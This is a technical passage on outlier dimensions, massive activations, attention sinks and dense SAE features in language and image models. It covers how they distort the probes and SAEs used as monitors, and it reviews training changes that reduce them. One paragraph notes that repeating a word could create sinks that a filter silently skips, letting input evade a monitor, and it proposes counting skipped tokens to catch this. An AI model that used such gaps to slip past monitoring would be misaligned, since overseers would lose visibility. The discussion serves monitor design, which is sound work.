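Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of BERT's outlier coordinates at each token correlated much more strongly than that of random coordinates with how often the token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation peaked in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the early layers for coordinate 308. The outlier coordinates also tended to be large at tokens that many other tokens attend to. Many tokens normally attend to the same few special tokens and punctuation marks, but in an example the researchers plotted, this pattern disappeared when they removed the outlier coordinates.

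They also tested whether token frequency causes the outliers by training a small BERT on text in which they had replaced many common tokens with random rare ones. Removing this model's most important outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 points in a model trained on normal text. But the altered text also made the whole model worse, so this is weak evidence that frequency causes the outliers.

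Losing a record of token frequency would usually matter little for a monitor, because anyone who has the text can look up how frequent each token is. But a coordinate that correlates with token frequency may also carry other information.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight newer models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was among the largest 1% of all activations in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers. They then tested how well each model predicted the next token with the outliers set to zero, and with all the other coordinates set to zero instead.

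| Model | Accuracy | Outliers removed | Only outliers kept | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted, only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 195 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 150 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 655 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 79 |

With only the outliers left, most of the models predicted a small set of very common tokens, such as "the", "in" and commas. In five of the eight models, including the first three in the table, the outliers consistently favoured frequent words. Removing the outliers had little effect in Gemma 2 9B and OPT-13B.

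A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations by that token's output weights and adding up the products. Macocco and colleagues split this sum into a part from the outliers and a part from all other coordinates. In Pythia 12B, the outliers added about 5 to the score of "the", even where the model correctly predicted "States". Because softmax exponentiates scores, adding 5 multiplies a token's odds by e⁵, or about 150. The model still predicted "States" because the other coordinates added even more to its score. The outliers therefore act much like a constant boost to common words, and the context mostly affects the rest of the sum.

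Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, where removing the outliers made the model predict common words more often. However, BERT fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text, and Puccetti and colleagues changed every layer, while Macocco and colleagues changed only the last. Most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so the explanation for one layer may not hold for another.

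Someone reading the topic of a text from the last layer could probably ignore a constant preference for "the", but ignoring it when reconstructing the model's predictions from the same activations would produce too many rare words.

### SAE features that are almost always active

SAEs provide another reason to be careful about what to discard. Some of their features are dense, meaning they are active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that these features reflect something in the activations themselves, rather than being by-products of training. The researchers removed the directions of the dense features from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features had no such effect.

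Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's feature activations cannot be negative, so it needs two features to represent both directions along one line.

The researchers found that some dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others respond to nouns, verbs and other words with meaning, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. In the middle layers, some pairs of features seem to represent whichever subject is active in the current text. Steering the model along one of these pairs moved its output towards a subject from the same text. A language model judging the match was unsure in 2 to 5% of cases, compared with 53 to 80% when it judged the output against subjects from other texts. A filter that removed every dense feature could therefore remove content.

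Another group of features affects the model's confidence. These features have almost no direct effect on any token's score, but they make the activation vector longer, so normalization shrinks everything else. Doubling the vector's length would halve all the scores, so a lead of 4 points between two tokens would become 2, and the odds would fall from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Removing one pair of these features made Gemma's predictions more confident, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the normalization factor fixed. A monitor that looks for uncertain or invented answers might need this signal.

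Dense features are active often but aren't necessarily large, so they may not be outliers. The best match for an outlier is a pair of features that reconstructs most of PC1. Neither feature had an obvious meaning or fit any of the other groups, which is consistent with setting PC1 aside. But the study explained fewer than half of the dense features it found, so the lack of an explanation is weak grounds for deleting a feature. The study also mostly examined a single model.

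### What a reader can drop

A probe or SAE that reads the content of a text usually doesn't need massive activations, because their values are nearly constant and most of the information they carry is which tokens have them. Replacing these values with a constant keeps the token's other coordinates, which dropping the whole token would lose.

When a column is large but nearly constant, subtracting its usual value is better than deleting the column. A column that averages 1,000 can still vary by 1 from token to token, as much as an ordinary column does, and deleting it would discard that variation for no benefit.

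Deleting an outlier dimension that varies widely without testing the effect is risky. The dimension may mostly track token frequency, position or punctuation, but what it tracks differs between models and layers. Standardizing it removes its excessive influence and keeps its information. A builder who still wants to drop it can train the probe with and without it and compare the two at the monitor's alarm threshold.

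Attention sinks are tokens, so dropping them means skipping positions. Skipping a line break or a beginning-of-sequence marker loses little information. Skipping sinks is riskier for a probe trained to read one position, such as the last token of the prompt, because a filter would remove the probe's only input if that token became a sink.

The system should still record whatever a probe, SAE or monitor sets aside. This takes one number per token for a direction such as PC1, or the position and length of each dropped vector for a filter. Without this record, an SAE's output cannot replace the original activations in the model. The record could also expose attempts to avoid the monitor. If a user creates sinks by repeating a word, a filter would skip the copies without raising an alarm. If the system counts skipped tokens, a sudden rise in their number would be easy to detect.

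## Do models trained without outliers solve the problem?

The remedies discussed so far work around outliers in a finished model, but a developer training a new model can change its attention layers, normalization or optimizer so that large outliers never form. Some of these designs shrink the largest activations by a factor of 10 to 300 without making the model worse at predicting text, and several large models already use one. It is less clear that these designs make a model easier to interpret, because hardly anyone has compared probes or SAEs on otherwise similar models with and without the changes.

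### Letting a head attend to nothing

Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort proposed two ways around this in 2023. One is a gate on the head's output, which later work developed further. The other, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

weight = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(score) + γ, 0, 1)

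Here γ is slightly below 0, and ζ is 1 or slightly more. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, any softmax weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly 0. A head can then give a token zero weight without pushing the scores further and further apart.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a simpler change, adding 1 to the denominator:

weight on token j = exp(scoreⱼ) / (1 + exp(score₁) + … + exp(score_n))

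The 1 in the softmax denominator acts like an extra token whose score and value vector are both zero. If a head gives each of 100 tokens a score of −10, together they receive about 0.5% of the attention, instead of the 100% they would get under standard softmax, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters, adding the 1 cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without hurting performance.

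OpenAI's gpt-oss goes one step further and replaces the 1 with exp(s), where s is a sink parameter that the model learns. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that this amounts to a gate. The share of attention left for real tokens is

1 − (sink's share) = sigmoid(L − s), where L = log(exp(score₁) + … + exp(score_n))

The head's output is this share multiplied by an ordinary weighted average over the real tokens. The sink parameter thus serves the same function as the first token in a standard model.

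The first token can still receive some attention, as in the remaining 4% in Kaul and colleagues' model, but Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in the sink-parameter models they plotted. Their plots show attention, not activation sizes, and activations can stay large after the sink is gone.

### Rotating the optimizer

Kaul and colleagues found that changing softmax removes only some of the outliers, so they combined this change with OrthoAdam, a version of the Adam optimizer. The table shows the effect of each change on the 130-million-parameter model. The activation figures are the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers. The last column shows how often the first token receives more attention than any other.

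| Change | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens | First token gets most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,018 | 1,015 | 53% |
| Extra 1 in softmax | 1,134 | 968 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam | 4,285 | 433 | 42% |
| Both | 318 | 262 | 2% |

The softmax change greatly reduces the massive activations at the first token but barely affects the outlier dimensions at other tokens. OrthoAdam reduces the outliers at those other tokens more than the softmax change does. This supports treating the two kinds of outlier as separate problems with partly separate causes.

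Ordinary Adam scales the step for each weight separately, which ties training to the coordinate axes. OrthoAdam draws a random rotation Q for each set of weights, keeps it fixed throughout training, and does the scaling in rotated coordinates:

change in weights = −η Qᵀ(m / √v)

Here m and v are Adam's running averages, calculated from the rotated gradient Qg instead of the gradient g. The optimizer's updates then don't systematically favour any particular coordinate of the residual stream.

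In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together cut the largest activation from 56,798 to 182 at the first token and from 7,051 to 132 elsewhere. Perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the standard model. After crude 4-bit rounding of the weights, perplexity rose to 13.6 for the new model and 3,578 for the standard one.

How well OrthoAdam works also depends on the normalization step. In short training runs, the largest activation was 44 with one gain for the whole vector, but 737 with a separate gain for each coordinate, as in Llama. Separate gains give individual coordinates a special role again, regardless of the optimizer.

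These figures may overstate the benefit for interpretability. Kaul and colleagues measured the largest coordinate and the kurtosis, and both would fall if training only spread the same outlier over many coordinates. In a vector of 2,048 coordinates, a plausible width for a model of this size, even spreading lowers a single peak 45-fold. Spreading could therefore account for most of the 53-fold drop at ordinary tokens, but the 312-fold drop at the first token is too large to explain this way. PC1's share of the variance would show how much of the outlier direction remains, because rotating the activations does not change it.

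### Gating the output of attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested about 30 gate designs, mainly on a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. The best design multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token's normalized vector x:

gated output = output ⊙ sigmoid(Wx)

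On average the gate let through only 12% of the output. The activation figures below are again averages over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each entry of the head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the vectors that heads copy | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
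| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

A gate whose value cannot fall below 0.5 leaves nearly all of the sink and most of the massive activation. This fits the theory that sinks let heads switch off. Gating the copied vectors removes most of the massive activation but leaves a substantial sink.

Developers have reasons unrelated to interpretability for adopting gates. The gates add less than 2% to running time, improve perplexity and make training more stable. In one comparison, training at a high learning rate collapsed without the gate and succeeded with it.

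The reduction was even larger in the Qwen models that Kim and colleagues probed, where the gate cut the largest coordinate from 17,536 to 378. In two versions of Pythia-410M that they trained, the largest coordinate fell from 320 to 67.

Kim and colleagues suggest that massive activations result from training gradients concentrating on the first token. Every later token that attends to the first token adds to the gradient it receives. In the ungated Pythia model, the gradient reaching the first token's copied vector was 25 times the average for other tokens. In the gated model, where the gate multiplies each contribution by a number below 1, the ratio was 5.7. Massive activations were also smaller in the gated model, which is consistent with this explanation but does not show that the concentrated gradient caused them.

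Gating weakens the dominant patterns in attention outputs without eliminating them. Kim and colleagues compared the outputs before and after the gate, standardizing each coordinate so that a uniform reduction in size would not affect the comparison. The patterns most closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their strength, and the least aligned kept 94.5%.

A largest coordinate of 378 can still be a problem. If a token's other 2,047 coordinates were each about 1 in size, that one value would make up 98.6% of the vector's squared length.

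### Suppressing activations and sinks separately

The gate on copied vectors suggests that massive activations and attention sinks can be reduced separately. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tests this more thoroughly with 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

| Model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
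| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a tanh function | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Gate on each entry of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on tokens 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 6% | 30,634 |

Perplexity stays within 0.3 of the baseline in every row, so good language modelling requires neither massive activations nor frequent sinks.

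Normalizing a layer's output limits how much that layer can add to the residual stream. If the output has 4,096 coordinates, its length after normalization is 64, so no coordinate can exceed 64 before the learned gains apply. The layer can then add a value in the thousands in one step only if its gains are very large. But Gemma 3 also normalizes its layers' outputs and still produces values too large for float16. The tanh function has a fixed maximum and acts on each coordinate separately, so a single huge coordinate cannot shrink all the others as it does in RMSNorm.

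For probes and SAEs, the size of the activations matters more than the attention pattern. The model in the last row has few sinks, but its largest activation is eight times the baseline's, so its SAEs could be even harder to train and evaluate. The models with extra normalization keep their sinks, but a sink token with ordinary activations would barely distort a monitor's average. So if a developer reports that a model has no attention sinks, we still know little about how easy it is to interpret.

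A small pilot study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), found the same separation in a model that takes a weighted selection of the outputs of all earlier layers instead of adding them up. This change lowered the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention going to sinks rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.2%.

The 7-billion-parameter models had much less training than current production models, and more training could change the figures. Doubling the baseline's training to 200 billion tokens raised the share of heads with sinks to 63% and lowered the largest activation to 1,848.

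### Registers in image models

The most direct test of whether removing outliers helps interpretability comes from image models. An image transformer divides a picture into patches and treats each one as a token. Some models reuse patches of plain background to store intermediate results, and those patches have activation vectors with very large norms. Registers are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, where the model can store these results instead.

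Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the patch activations of DINOv2-base, an image model from Meta. They compared the standard model with a version trained with four registers. They also added a register to the standard model without retraining it, by redirecting the output of 2 or 50 neurons to the register.

| Version | PC1's share of variance | Longest vector relative to median | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained |
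|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Standard, SAE with PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 33.3% |
| Register added, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% |
| Register added, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% |

With registers, the total error rises until it almost equals the content error, so the usual score becomes a reliable guide to what the SAE captures. But the content error also rises, from 34% to 44%, and the dictionaries become less reproducible by the usual test. The share of features that recur in another training run falls from 29% to 16%.

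The higher content error does not necessarily mean that registers make the model harder to interpret. The standard model's unusually long vectors may also add easily reconstructed variance outside PC1, which would make the original 34% look better than it should. The experiment used only 512 training images. It shows that registers fix the measurement but provides no evidence that they improve the features.

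Blocking the outlier tokens inside an image model works less well. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, which matches images with text and normally has massive activations in two or three patches per image. When they prevented other tokens from attending to those patches, new patches developed massive activations and became sinks instead. Blocking the new patches led to further replacements, in a roughly fixed order. The paper also cites earlier work in which registers reduced the number of massive tokens but did not remove all the artifacts from the model's features.

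### Gated language models in use

Several recent open models have one of these attention designs. According to Fu and colleagues, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 use sink parameters, while Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gates. Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 use standard attention, as do most open models.

No published study seems to have compared SAEs on language models that differ only in whether they have a gate. The closest is *Qwen-Scope*, which applies one training recipe to Qwen3, without gates, and Qwen3.5, with them. The two models with the most oversized activations, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, both lack gates. We would expect this if gates help, but the two families also differ in other ways, and the Qwen Team applied the same filter to both. The SAEs are public, so other researchers could measure their content error.

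Kim and colleagues tested probes directly and found that the gate made them easier to train but gave well-trained probes no clear advantage.

Nearly all of these changes must be made during training, so they don't help with models that people already use. The register that Delisle and Tan added to an already trained model is an exception, but they tested it only on images. They found that PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, a standard model.
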